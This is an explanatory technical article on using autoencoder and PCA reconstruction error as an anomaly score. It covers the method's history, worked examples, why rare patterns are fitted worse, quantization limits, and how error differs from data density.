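# Reconstruction error as an anomaly score

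## How a model that rebuilds its inputs can flag unusual ones

Anomaly detection means finding the items in a dataset that do not belong, such as a failing bearing, a malicious log-in or a lesion on a scan. Labelled examples of anomalies are usually scarce, and the next fault may look like none of the earlier ones. Many methods therefore model the ordinary data and measure how badly each new item fits. Reconstruction error is one such measure. A model compresses an input and rebuilds it from the compressed version. The distance between the original and the rebuilt copy is the input's anomaly score. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) lists predictive maintenance, network security, industrial inspection, medical imaging and video surveillance among the fields that use this method.

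The usual model is an autoencoder, a neural network in two parts. The encoder turns an input $x$, a list of $n$ numbers, into a shorter list of $k$ numbers, the latent representation. The decoder turns those $k$ numbers back into $n$ numbers, the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts both parts until the reconstructions lie as close as possible to the inputs, on average over the training data. Nobody has to label anything, because each input serves as its own target. The score is then the squared error

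$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j-\hat{x}_j)^2 .$$

Some works leave out the division by $n$ and sum the squares. For inputs of a fixed size the two versions rank everything identically.

Compression matters as much as rebuilding, because a network with room to pass all $n$ numbers through could copy any input, ordinary or strange, and every score would be close to zero. The bottleneck prevents this by limiting either the size of the latent representation or how much information it can carry. For example, *Searching for New Physics with Deep Autoencoders* (Farina, Nakai and Shih, 2018) compressed images of simulated particle collisions from 1,369 pixels to six numbers. Six numbers cannot specify 1,369 pixels one by one, so the decoder has to fill in most of the picture from regularities in its training data, such as which pixels tend to be bright together. The network therefore returns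 an input that shares those regularities nearly intact, but alters one that breaks them. Farina and colleagues chose six because extra latent dimensions beyond about that number hardly lowered the average error, a choice that did not require any examples of anomalies.

### The simplest case: principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a much older statistical technique that also compresses and rebuilds data, using straight lines and flat planes. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. It encodes an input by keeping only the first few of these components and decodes it by mapping them back into the original space. Plaut (2018) explains in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* that PCA gives the least total squared reconstruction error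 of all linear ways to compress data to a given number of dimensions. An autoencoder with one hidden layer and no non-linear functions, trained to its optimum on squared error, projects onto the same subspace as PCA. Its latent values differ from PCA's, but its reconstructions are the same, and so are its anomaly scores.

Take two independent variables, both centred on zero, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. Nearly all the variation lies along the first variable, so that axis is the first principal component. A model that keeps only this component rebuilds every point $(a, b)$ as $(a, 0)$: it retains the first coordinate and fills in the average for the second. The summed squared error is therefore

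$$(a-a)^2 + (b-0)^2 = b^2 .$$

The model reconstructs the point (20, 0.5) as (20, 0), with an error of 0.25, and the point (0, 3) as (0, 0), with an error of 9. The average error over the whole data set is 1, the variance of the second variable, so (0, 3) scores nine times the average and (20, 0.5) a quarter of it. Yet (20, 0.5) lies more than six times as far from the centre of the data. The score depends only on a point's distance from the direction that the model kept, so position along that direction makes no difference.

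This is useful because the variables in most real data are correlated, and an input can violate their relation without being extreme on any one of them. Jolliffe (2002), a textbook on PCA, gives the example of a data set of healthy children between 5 and 15 years old in which one record has a height of 175 cm and a weight of 25 kg. The height is plausible for an older child and the weight for a very young one, so separate limits on each variable would not flag the record, but the combination is virtually impossible. The first principal component is roughly overall size, and the second is the contrast between height and weight, which varies little among real children. The record is average on the first component and extreme on the second. A model that keeps only the first rebuilds it as a child of medium size with a weight to match, so the error is large. A scatter plot of the two variables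 would also reveal this record, but with fifty variables an outlier may not show up on any plot of two at a time.

Using the error as an anomaly score requires a further assumption, that a model fitted to normal data rebuilds anomalies worse than it rebuilds normal data. ("Normal" here means ordinary for the task, not normally distributed.) In the ideal case, which Bouman and Heskes express as a formula, every anomaly scores higher than every normal input. The training objective doesn't guarantee this. Training reduces errors on the training data but doesn't directly constrain errors elsewhere, and Bouman and Heskes prove that even PCA can perfectly rebuild some points far from that data.

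### Rare, anomalous, noisy and out-of-distribution inputs

Jolliffe notes that statisticians have no agreed definition of an outlier. *Outlier Detection Using Replicator Neural Networks* (Hawkins, He and colleagues, 2002) adopts the statistician D. M. Hawkins's 1980 definition of an outlier as an observation so far out of line with the others that one suspects a different mechanism produced it. An observation can be out of line without having a different origin, and vice versa.

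A rare input comes from a low-probability part of the data, whether or not anyone wants it flagged. Jolliffe analyses seven body measurements of 28 students, and one man stands out because he has the joint largest chest in the group, although only three of the other 16 men are shorter and only two have a smaller waist. His record contains no error, and Jolliffe guesses that he was a body builder.

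An anomaly is an input that the user wants flagged because a different process produced it. Suppose a child's record shows a height of 175 cm and a weight of 25 kg because a clerk mistyped the first digit of 65. The typing error is the different process, and whoever keeps the records would want to know about it. Anomalies are often rare, but a network under sustained attack may carry more hostile traffic than ordinary traffic.

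Noise is random variation that can't be predicted from the rest of the input. If an ordinary child fidgets on the scales and the reading is two kilograms off, the record still came from the usual process, but the model will fail to rebuild the two-kilogram difference.

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different population than the training data, such as an adult's record given to a model trained on children's records. Such inputs also cause problems for classifiers. TU Delft's *One-class Classification* page describes a program that sorts apples from pears and labels an object unlike either as a pear, because those are its only two labels. Whether an out-of-distribution input is also an anomaly depends on what the user wants to detect. If a children's clinic has started admitting adults, an alarm for each adult would be a nuisance.

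All four kinds of input can produce a high reconstruction error, and the error is a single number that doesn't indicate its cause. Someone who searches for anomalies by listing high errors may therefore find body builders and fidgeting children instead.

### Training data, false alarms and AUROC

The model can be trained on normal data only or on an unlabelled mixture. In the normal-only setting, someone has vouched that the data is normal, for instance by inspecting every part that went into it, and anomalies appear only once the model is in use. In the unlabelled-mixture setting, the model trains on all the available data, including unknown anomalies, and often then scores the same records. The names for these settings vary. Bouman and Heskes call normal-only training semi-supervised and mention that older work calls it one-class classification, while Farina and colleagues call it weakly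 supervised. Most people call training on a mixture unsupervised.

Training only on normal data is simpler in principle, but someone has to confirm that the data are normal. Farina and colleagues regard the need for accurate background-only samples as the main weakness of this approach in particle physics, where the clean sample may have to come from a simulation that does not quite match the real detector. Training on a mixture of normal and anomalous data avoids that problem, but the anomalies then influence the model. Jolliffe warns that in a small sample a few extreme observations can pull the last principal components so far towards themselves that those components describe the outliers and no longer expose them. He suggests refitting the model with each observation left out in turn, which takes a lot of computation. However, when Farina and colleagues mixed their target signal into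 the training data, detection was barely worse even when the signal made up 10% of the sample.

The user sets a threshold and flags every input that scores above it. The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that are flagged. If the second variable in the two-variable example follows a bell curve, a threshold of 4 flags every normal point more than two standard deviations from the mean, which gives a false positive rate of about 4.6%. Raising the threshold to 9 cuts the rate to about 0.3%, but the detector then misses any anomaly with an error between 4 and 9.

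The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from high to low. Farina and colleagues trained autoencoders on ordinary jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions, and tested them on jets from top quarks, which stood in for an unknown signal. Their convolutional autoencoder (a network type suited to images) caught 70% of the top-quark jets at a false positive rate of 10%, and 19% at a rate of 1%.

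The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. Suppose three normal inputs have errors of 0.1, 0.4 and 2, and two anomalies have errors of 1 and 9. The anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that normal inputs tend to score above anomalies. The AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it needs no threshold. However, it averages over thresholds that nobody would use, and it doesn't depend on how common anomalies are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms.

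### From PCA residuals to autoencoders

The score is older than its use with neural networks. Jolliffe traces it to a 1964 paper by the statistician C. R. Rao, who proposed summing the squares of an observation's values on the last few principal components. A compressed version leaves out those components, so Rao's sum equals the squared reconstruction error, which is $b^2$ in the two-variable example.

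Jackson and Mudholkar (1979), in *Control Procedures for Residuals Associated with Principal Component Analysis*, turned the idea into a tool for industrial quality control. Their residuals are the differences between the original observations and the predictions from an incomplete set of components. They gave one procedure for testing a single observation and another for testing a group. Both assume that the user already knows the variances and correlations of the process, which Jackson and Mudholkar thought reasonable for many quality control applications. This resembles the normal-only setting, since the user must know the ordinary process before testing anything against it. The documentation of the statistics package JMP (2026) still describes a control chart for the method, under the name squared prediction error.

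Researchers began using neural networks for this in the 1990s. In *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*, Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck (1995) trained an autoencoder on examples of one class and used its reconstruction errors to classify new cases. They expected it to reconstruct members of that class accurately and everything else poorly. They compared their system, Hippo, with C4.5, a standard program for building decision trees. Unlike a decision tree, which needs examples from both classes, this kind of autoencoder can be trained on just one.

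Seven years later Hawkins and colleagues applied replicator networks, which are autoencoders with three hidden layers, to the unlabelled mixture. They described their study as the first to use such networks for finding outliers, although Japkowicz and colleagues had already built a detector on the same principle. Their main test used a public set of network connection records, which they split by type of service. They trained a separate replicator network for each type on three numbers per connection: its duration and the bytes sent each way. The middle layer also had three units, so the latent representation was as long as the input. The bottleneck was a staircase function that restricted each of these units to four levels, leaving 64 possible codes.

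For web connections, the training sample held 5,674 records, 22 of them intrusions. Hawkins and colleagues then scored all 567,497 web connections, and the top one percent by error contained all 2,211 intrusions. This ranking is excellent, with a false positive rate of about 0.6%, but about 3,460 of the 5,670 connections in that top one percent, or about six in ten, were harmless. The latent codes separated intrusions from normal connections better than the errors did here, with a single code holding 2,202 of the intrusions and only 31 normal connections.

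A second test used records of breast tumours, 444 benign and 39 malignant. The 40 records with the highest errors included 30 of the malignant ones; about three would be expected by chance. In both tests, Hawkins and colleagues made the anomalies rare themselves. Attacks made up 80% of the original network data, too many to count as outliers, so the researchers kept only connections with a successful log-in, of which 0.5% were intrusions. They also dropped five of every six malignant records from the tumour data. The tests support the method for data in which anomalies are already scarce, but they don't show that it would have worked on the original data.

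The method suits spacecraft because nobody can inspect a satellite in orbit, and the ground station has only telemetry to go on. *Spacecraft telemetry data monitoring by dimensionality reduction techniques* (Yairi, Inui and colleagues, 2010) describes the general scheme of learning to compress and rebuild normal telemetry, then checking how accurately new telemetry can be rebuilt the same way. *Dimensionality Reduction with the Autoencoder for Anomaly Detection of Spacecrafts* (Sakurada and Yairi, 2014) uses an autoencoder for this and compares it with PCA. The data were 17 temperatures, voltages, currents and similar readings from a Japanese test satellite over 965 time steps. Sakurada and Yairi trained on the first 600 steps and tested on the remaining 365, which included a real fault near the end.

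With six latent dimensions the two methods did equally well, and both errors rose clearly around the fault. Sakurada and Yairi then raised the number of dimensions to 17, the same as the number of readings. PCA now rebuilt everything, including the fault, with errors of around $10^{-14}$, which is rounding error, so the fault no longer stood out. The autoencoder with 17 hidden units still flagged it. Sakurada and Yairi credit a penalty on large weights in the training objective with keeping the network from overfitting, however many units it has. One fault on one satellite is weak evidence for preferring autoencoders in general, but the PCA result would hold for any data, because PCA copies every input exactly when it keeps all its components.

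They also tried kernel PCA, a non-linear version of PCA. It too flagged the fault, but with 30 dimensions its reconstructions followed the data closely only up to step 600, where the training data ended. The reconstructions then abruptly drifted away, hundreds of steps before anything went wrong on board. Sakurada and Yairi attributed the jump to overfitting. An operator watching that error would have seen it rise on healthy telemetry.

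## Why common patterns are fitted better than rare ones

Training lowers the average error, which weights each pattern by how often it appears. A model that cannot fit every pattern therefore achieves the lowest average error by fitting the frequent ones and leaving the rare ones with most of their error. The size of this gap depends on what limits the model. If the latent representation is too small, the model may rebuild one pattern perfectly and omit an equally large but rarer one. Having too few distinct codes has a much weaker effect, which almost disappears once the data vary in hundreds of dimensions.

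### Too little room in the latent representation

Suppose every input is a sum of features, which are fixed patterns, such as a stripe in an image, that some inputs contain and others don't. A feature appears in a fraction $f$ of inputs, and is equally likely to have a plus sign (a bright stripe) or a minus sign (a dark stripe). It has size $a$, meaning that leaving it out of the reconstruction of an input that contains it adds $a^2$ to the summed squared error. The features occur independently and are orthogonal, so their squared errors add up. The model is linear and can represent only a few of them.

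Leaving a feature out costs $a^2$ on each input that contains it and nothing on the others. Encoding it therefore lowers the average error by

$$f \times a^2 .$$

Here are three examples:

| Feature | Frequency | Size | Average error saved by encoding it | Error when present, if the model leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.01 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| C | 0.001 | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |

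A model with room for one feature should keep B, although A is fifty times as common. A model with room for two should keep A and B. An input containing C then scores 100, while one containing B scores zero, even though B and C are equally large. Anomaly detection relies on this difference in scores. PCA keeps the same features, because the variance of the data along a feature's direction is exactly $fa^2$.

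The random sign simplifies the arithmetic but matters little for rare features. If A always had a plus sign, the decoder could add half of A to every reconstruction, and encoding A would reduce the expected squared error by only $f(1-f)a^2 = 0.25$. For C, a fixed sign would change the reduction from 0.1 to 0.0999.

The rule also applies to some non-linear networks. If an autoencoder has one hidden layer of non-linear units and a linear output layer, all its outputs lie on a flat surface with as many dimensions as there are hidden units, and PCA finds the best such surface. Refinetti and Goldt (2022) therefore treat the PCA error as the lower limit for these networks in *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders*. A deep decoder can get below this limit. For example, if two features never occur together, a single latent number can encode both, with 1 and −1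 for the first and 2 and −2 for the second.

The saving $fa^2$ determines whether the model leaves a feature out, but the effect on the score depends only on $a^2$. Suppose a feature D is as rare as C and has a size of 0.1. Encoding D would save 0.00001 on average, so the model drops it, and the error of an input containing D rises by 0.01. If the model has no room for A either, half of all inputs have an error of 1 or more, and no threshold will pick out the inputs containing D.

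Noise makes small features even harder to detect. Suppose each input has 1,000 measurements, each with random noise of standard deviation 1 that the model can't reconstruct. Ordinary inputs then have a summed error of around 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. Leaving out C adds 100, a little over two standard deviations. Leaving out an equally rare feature of size 3 adds only 9, about 0.2 standard deviations, which is too little to notice.

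How much a pattern adds to the squared error may have little to do with its importance. In an image of a million pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, a hairline crack that changes 20 pixels by 0.5 adds 5 to the summed squared error if the model fails to reconstruct it. A lamp that brightens every pixel by 0.01 adds 100 if the model fails to reconstruct the extra brightness.

It is safer to infer that an input is rare because its error is high than to infer that its error is high because it is rare. In the model that keeps A and B, each omitted feature would have reduced the average error by less than 0.5, so a feature that causes an error of 100 must have a frequency below 0.5%. Markov's inequality gives a similar limit for any model and any data, since at most one input in a hundred can have an error of a hundred times the average or more. This limit applies only to the data used to compute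 the average. If conditions change after training, high errors can become common, as they did on healthy telemetry in Sakurada and Yairi's test of kernel PCA.

A feature that never occurred in training has a frequency of zero, so encoding it would not have reduced the training error. Its score is the full $a^2$ if it lies at right angles to every direction the model kept, and zero if it lies along one of them.

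### Too little training

Even a model with room for every feature can fit rare features worse if training stops early. Gradient descent changes each weight by a small step in the direction that lowers the error on the current batch of inputs. When an input doesn't contain a feature, the feature's entry in the latent representation is zero, so the decoder weights attached to that entry don't affect the output and receive no correction. Only the fraction $f$ of inputs that contain the feature contribute to correcting those weights.

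Let $w$ be the decoder's current version of the feature and $w^*$ the correct one. If the encoder already produces the right codes, the average gradient is $f(w - w^*)$. With learning rate $\eta$, the gap after training time $t$ is

$$w(t) - w^* = e^{-\eta f t}\,\bigl(w(0) - w^*\bigr).$$

The decoder therefore takes 500 times as long to close the same fraction of the gap for feature C as for feature A. By the time it has closed 99% of the gap for A, it has closed less than 1% for C. The size of a feature doesn't affect this rate.

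*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to many overlapping features. A sparse autoencoder has a wide code in which only a few entries are active for any one input. Researchers often train these models on the internal activations of language models, where some concepts occur far less often than others. Vafaii and colleagues prove that, with fixed codes, ordinary gradient descent takes at least $f_{\max}/f_{\min}$ times as long in its slowest direction as in its fastest.

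If the frequencies follow a power law, so that the $i$-th most common of $K$ features has a frequency proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, the slowest direction takes at least $K^{\alpha}$ times as long as the fastest. For 16,384 features and $\alpha = 1$, that is a factor of 16,384. Many sparse autoencoders use Adam, an optimiser that takes relatively larger steps for weights whose recent gradients were small, but this only partly helps. For the simplified case of known codes and fixed step scaling, Vafaii and colleagues derive a lower bound of $K^{\alpha/2}$ under Adam, which is still 128 in the same example.

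Their remedy is the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the model's probability distribution rather than how far it moves the weights. For the decoder, this means dividing the gradient by the average squares and products of the code entries. For an isolated feature that is either on or off, the average square is its frequency $f$, which cancels the factor of $f$ in the gradient, so the decoder learns rare and common features at the same rate. The proof requires that the codes for a batch stay fixed while the decoder changes, and that averages under the model's distribution match those in the batch. Real training meets these conditions only approximately.

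Vafaii and colleagues therefore also tested the idea on synthetic data, using a model they call BeFOND. The data contained 16,384 known features packed into 768 dimensions. Every model had 16,384 code entries, one for each feature, so a lack of entries could not explain a failure on the rare ones. They measured how well each model detected the rarest quarter of the features, using a score that penalises both misses and false alarms. BeFOND beat every baseline on this measure and also recovered the directions of the features more accurately overall.

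BeFOND differs from the baselines in more than its learning rule. It has no encoder and finds each code by repeated refinement, which helps to separate overlapping features. However, separately tuned variants with ordinary gradients recovered the features less well and needed more decoder updates. Vafaii and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the encoder of a trained sparse autoencoder with iterative refinement but kept its decoder. This change did not close the gap in feature recovery. Both results suggest that slow learning in the decoder is part of the problem.

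Learning rare features faster can make anomaly detection harder, because a rare pattern stands out only while the model reconstructs it poorly. An optimiser that helps the model learn rare patterns as quickly as common ones therefore removes some of the signal. Longer training has the same effect, and a large network may eventually memorise individual anomalies in its training data.

### The order in which networks learn

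These calculations are for an encoder that already works. When the encoder has to learn too, the size of a pattern also affects how fast the network learns it. Refinetti and Goldt analysed autoencoders with a single hidden layer of a few non-linear units. They assumed a very large number of input dimensions, data with a few strong directions of variation plus noise, and training that never repeats an input. Under these conditions, the network learns each principal component at a speed that scales with the component's variance.

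In the feature model, that variance is $fa^2$. The network thus learns features in roughly the order in which a tight bottleneck would keep them, and stopping early resembles choosing a smaller bottleneck. Refinetti and Goldt illustrate this with a simulation of a network with three hidden units, trained on 1,000-dimensional inputs with three strong components. The error fell in sudden steps separated by plateaus. The error on each plateau matched that of PCA with a given number of components, and at each drop the network learned another component. Stopping this training on an early plateau would give a three-unit network that scored inputs much as PCA does with fewer components.

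The steps are clear only when the variances of the components differ enough. Refinetti and Goldt derived their equations with heuristic methods from statistical physics and left a rigorous proof to later work, but the equations closely matched the simulated training. They also described training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

In a larger experiment, described in *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders*, Weinmann and Klopotek (2026) trained 972 autoencoders on the Ising model, an idealised magnet in which each cell of a 16 × 16 grid points up or down and neighbouring cells tend to agree. For the runs with eight latent dimensions and a medium learning rate, they split the reconstruction error among the 13 leading principal components of the training data. These networks learned the components mostly at the same time, and not in order of variance.

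The two set-ups differ in several ways that could explain this. Weinmann and Klopotek used Adam, which evens out learning speeds, and networks with up to 16 hidden layers on each side of the bottleneck. They also trained the networks on the same data between ten and a thousand times. Many components of the Ising grids also have similar variances and come in groups of, for example, four. Refinetti and Goldt's theory predicts no clear steps within such a group.

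Almost all of the Ising networks learned the average of the whole grid before they learned local detail, as expected from the variance rule. A single fixed output for all grids gives an error of about 0.25, while filling each grid with its own average gives about 0.1, so learning the average removes more than half of the error. The Ising result is evidence against a strict sequence of components, but much weaker evidence against the general tendency to learn first what reduces the average error most.

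After training, the networks rebuilt the most disordered grids too smoothly, especially when the bottleneck was small. The experiment can't separate two possible causes of the high errors on these grids. One is rarity, since the training data contained no grids as disordered as these. The other is that disordered grids contain the most fine detail, which a small bottleneck has trouble storing even when it is common.

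Some of the deepest networks, trained at the highest learning rate, learned only to return the same nearly uniform grid for every input. Every cell of their output was slightly above 0.5, and since every cell in the data is either 0 or 1, the error was about 0.25 on any grid. These networks would be useless as anomaly detectors, although their training error dropped sharply at the start.

### Too few distinct codes

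Some bottlenecks limit the number of possible codes instead of the number of dimensions. For example, the replicator networks of Hawkins and colleagues had 64 possible codes. Vector quantization, the simplest model of this kind, places $n$ code points in the data space and reconstructs each input as the nearest point. To minimise the average squared error, the designer must decide how many points to place in common regions and how many in rare ones.

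Let $p(x)$ be the density of the data near $x$, and let $n\lambda(x)$ be the number of code points per unit volume there. Each point then serves a cell of volume $1/(n\lambda)$. In $d$ dimensions the width of a cell grows as the $d$-th root of its volume, so the local squared error $e(x)$ is proportional to $(n\lambda)^{-2/d}$, and the average error is proportional to

$$\int p(x)\,\lambda(x)^{-2/d}\,dx .$$

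At the optimum, moving a few points from one region to another brings no gain. The benefit of an extra point, which is proportional to $p\,\lambda^{-2/d-1}$, must therefore be the same everywhere. Solving for $\lambda$ and substituting it into the local error gives

$$\lambda(x) \propto p(x)^{d/(d+2)}, \qquad e(x) \propto p(x)^{-2/(d+2)} .$$

*Quantizing Multiple Sources to a Common Cluster Center* (Koyuncu, 2020) gives the formula for $\lambda$ as a known result for large $n$. With this arrangement, every cell contributes equally to the average error, because cells in rare regions have larger errors but receive fewer data points.

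Rare inputs do have larger errors, then, but the exponent shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. When the density drops by a factor of 100, the optimal arrangement changes as follows:

| Dimensions | Code points per unit volume fall by a factor of | Squared error rises by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 66 | about 1.5 |
| 200 | 96 | about 1.05 |

In 200 dimensions, each cell in the rare region has 96 times the volume of a cell in the common region but is only about 2.3% wider in every direction, so its squared error is less than 5% larger. Noise or a slight imperfection in the model could easily hide this difference.

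The relevant $d$ is the number of dimensions in which the data really vary. Photographs of one machine part under a fixed camera may have a million pixels but differ in only a few respects, such as position and lighting. If code points were placed along those few directions, rarity would have a strong effect on the error. The formula also applies only where the data have some density and code points lie close together. An input far from every code point has a large error whatever $d$ is.

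The intrusion test of Hawkins and colleagues had three inputs. In three dimensions, a hundredfold drop in density raises the error 6.3 times. This is only a rough guide to their networks, because the formula assumes many codes and 64 is few. Most autoencoders have continuous latent values rather than discrete code points, so for them the calculation is an idealised picture of the effect of limited information.

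The calculation also assumes that every code has the same length. A coder could instead give common codes short labels and rare codes long ones, as Morse code does with letters, and limit only the average length. The best arrangement is then different. In one dimension, with cells of width $\Delta(x)$, Bennett's integral gives the average squared error:

$$D = \frac{1}{12}\int \Delta(x)^2\, p(x)\, dx .$$

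*Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) explains the factor of 12. An input is about equally likely to fall anywhere in its cell, and the average squared distance to the centre of an interval of width $\Delta$ is $\Delta^2/12$.

A cell near $x$ holds about $p(x)\Delta(x)$ of the data, so its ideal label is $-\log_2\bigl(p(x)\Delta(x)\bigr)$ bits long. Since the density is given, fixing the average label length also fixes the average of $\log \Delta(x)$. For a fixed average logarithm, the average squared width is smallest when all widths are equal. The optimal cells are therefore equally wide, and the squared error is $\Delta^2/12$ for both common and rare inputs.

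The error no longer depends on how rare an input is, but the code length does. A hundredfold drop in density adds $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, to the label. Unlike the rise in error under fixed-length codes, this increase is the same in 2 dimensions as in 200. An ordinary autoencoder is closer to the fixed-length case, because it gives every input a latent representation of the same size. But if a model can use more of its code for unusual inputs, a detector that uses only the error may miss the better signal.

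### A theorem for anomalies absent from training

When a model is trained only on normal data, the patterns that distinguish anomalies may never appear in training. Chen and Liu (2026) study this case for a small network in *Two-Layer Convolutional Autoencoders Trained on Normal Data Provably Detect Unseen Anomalies*. A convolutional network slides small filters, called kernels, across an image and responds where the image matches them. Chen and Liu define a cone set for each feature, roughly a set of directions around it, and track how the kernels change during training.

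Chen and Liu prove that the cone sets of the normal features absorb the kernels. The network reconstructs every input with these kernels, which align better with normal features than with anomalous ones, so normal inputs have smaller errors. This fits the gradient argument, in which a feature that never occurs pulls no weights towards itself. Chen and Liu also analyse how the kernels move during training, whereas the simpler argument relies on the assumption that the codes are correct. Their experiments on synthetic data support the theorem, and they show that kernels behave similarly on real data.

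The theorem covers two-layer networks trained on normal data, so it doesn't establish what happens in deep networks or when the training set contains unlabelled anomalies. The mechanism also depends on anomalies having features that normal data lack. A circuit board with two correct components swapped consists of familiar features in the wrong places, and kernels that match those features might rebuild it well. The theorem is consistent with the proof by Bouman and Heskes that a model can perfectly rebuild some points far from the normal data, since a point can be far away without containing any unfamiliar feature.

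## What the error measures, and what it misses

Reconstruction error and data density (probability per unit volume) can rank the same two inputs in opposite orders, so a high error is not a reliable sign that an input lies where density is low. This can happen with PCA on Gaussian data, where both quantities have simple formulas.

### Distance from the subspace and position inside it

Let $z_j$ be an input's position along the $j$-th principal component, measured from the mean, and let $\lambda_j$ be the variance of the data in that direction. If the model keeps the first $k$ components, the log-density splits into two parts:

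$$\log p(x) = \text{constant} - \frac12\sum_{j\le k}\frac{z_j^2}{\lambda_j} - \frac12\sum_{j>k}\frac{z_j^2}{\lambda_j} .$$

The sum over $j\le k$ measures how unusual the input's position is within the subspace the model keeps, and the sum over $j>k$ measures how far the input lies from that subspace. Both measure distance in standard deviations. PCA's summed squared error, $\sum_{j>k} z_j^2$, ignores the position within the subspace and does not divide by $\lambda_j$.

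In the two-variable example, the standard deviations are 10 and 1, and the model keeps only the first variable. The point (50, 0) is five standard deviations from the centre, so its squared standardized distance is 25, compared with 9 for (0, 3). The density at (50, 0) is therefore lower than at (0, 3) by a factor of $e^{(25-9)/2}$, or about 3,000. Yet the model rebuilds (50, 0) perfectly and gives (0, 3) an error of 9.

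The proof by Bouman and Heskes generalises this example. Projection leaves a point in the retained subspace unchanged, so its error is zero. If we start from the projection of a training point at the outer edge of the data and keep moving outwards within the subspace, the distance to every training point grows without limit while the error stays at zero. The same holds for linear autoencoders trained to their optimum, and non-linear networks can also assign low error to some points far from the training data.

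Reconstruction error can miss extreme values when the variables keep their usual relationship. This is harmless if the data describe a very tall child whose weight matches their height, but dangerous if a pump runs far too fast and its pressure and power draw rise in proportion. Engineers in industrial quality control therefore often also chart the position inside the subspace, using a statistic called Hotelling's $T^2$.

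Not dividing by $\lambda_j$ can also hide an anomaly. Suppose there is a third independent variable with a standard deviation of 0.1, which the model also drops. A point that differs from the mean by 1 in this variable alone is ten standard deviations away, but its error is 1, slightly below the average of 1.01.

### Low error between two clusters

Theoretical work has established precisely what the error measures for denoising autoencoders, a family of non-linear autoencoders. Training adds random noise to each input and penalises the distance between the output and the clean original. Alain and Bengio (2012) derived the best possible output for small noise in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*.

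Suppose the noise $\epsilon$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and the network receives $y = x + \epsilon$. Under squared error, the best output is the average of all the originals that could have produced $y$, weighted by how likely each one is:

$$r(y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[p(y-\epsilon)\,(y-\epsilon)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[p(y-\epsilon)\right]} .$$

For small noise, $p(y-\epsilon)$ is roughly $p(y) - \epsilon\cdot\nabla p(y)$. The noise averages to zero and its square to $\sigma^2$, so the numerator becomes $p(y)\,y + \sigma^2\nabla p(y)$ and the denominator becomes $p(y)$. Dividing gives

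$$r(y) - y \approx \sigma^2\,\frac{\nabla p(y)}{p(y)} = \sigma^2\,\nabla\log p(y) .$$

The network moves each input towards more common inputs by a distance proportional to the slope of the log-density. The anomaly score is the square of that distance, $\sigma^4\,|\nabla\log p|^2$, so it depends on how steep the log-density is, not how high it is. In the two-variable example, the slope is 0.5 at (50, 0) and 3 at (0, 3). A denoising autoencoder would therefore give (50, 0) a positive error, but only 1/36 of the error at (0, 3).

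The slope of the log-density is zero at a local minimum as well as at a peak. Suppose a variable follows an equal mixture of two Gaussians with unit variance, centred on −4 and 4. The density at the midpoint is $2e^{-8}$, or about 1/1,500, of the density at either peak. The slope of the log-density is $-x + 4\tanh(4x)$, which is zero at the midpoint. The ideal network therefore returns the midpoint unchanged, with an error of zero, while the ordinary point 5, one standard deviation beyond the peak, has an error of $\sigma^4$.

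This blind spot is narrow. Only points within about 0.07 of the midpoint score lower than the point at 5, and about two inputs in 100,000 fall there. A real network would have hardly any training data in that gap, so its output could differ from the ideal in either direction.

Alain and Bengio trained a denoising autoencoder on 10,000 points along a two-dimensional spiral and drew arrows from positions in the plane towards their reconstructions. The arrows pointed to the nearest arm of the spiral. They shrank to almost nothing both on the arms and halfway between them, where the direction has to flip from one arm to the other. Alain and Bengio trained the model several times and showed two of the most visually appealing results, so the experiment illustrates their theorem but doesn't measure how often real networks behave this way. The theorem assumes unlimited capacity and noise approaching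 zero.

The result contradicted an earlier view of reconstruction error as an energy, a quantity that is low wherever the density is high. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, also warns against equating low reconstruction error with high probability. The reconstructions contain information about density, but a single error isn't enough to recover it. Dividing the arrows by $\sigma^2$ and adding them up along a path gives the difference in log-density between its two ends. In the mixture example, a path from a peak to the midpoint would give −7.3, the logarithm of about 1/1,500. In a trained network the total may depend on the path, because the arrows need not be the slope of a single function.

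The steepness of the log-density may itself be a useful signal. *A Case for the Score* (2019) proposes rating how abnormal each pixel is by the size of the log-density's gradient at that pixel. (Statisticians call this gradient the "score", which is unrelated to anomaly scores.) The proposal rests partly on the conjecture that most reconstruction-based detectors work because they approximate this gradient.

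### Training the error to follow the density

Ideally, according to *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025), the error would rise as the density of the training data falls. Ordinary training can't ensure this. Das, Ostertag-Henning and colleagues (2026), in *NAE, Statistically*, studied a normalized autoencoder, whose training also raises the error away from the data. It treats the squared error $E(x)$ as an energy and defines a density from it:

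$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)/T}}{Z} .$$

Here $T$ sets the scale, and $Z$ is the constant that makes the total probability equal to 1. Maximising the likelihood of the data under this density lowers the error on training inputs and raises it on samples drawn from the model's density. To draw a sample, the algorithm starts from a decoder output and repeatedly moves towards lower error, with random noise added. Where the network reconstructs inputs well but data are rare, the model produces too many samples, and training raises the error there. The two effects balance when the model's density matches the data's density, and then $E(x)/T$ equals $-\log p(x)$ plus a constant.

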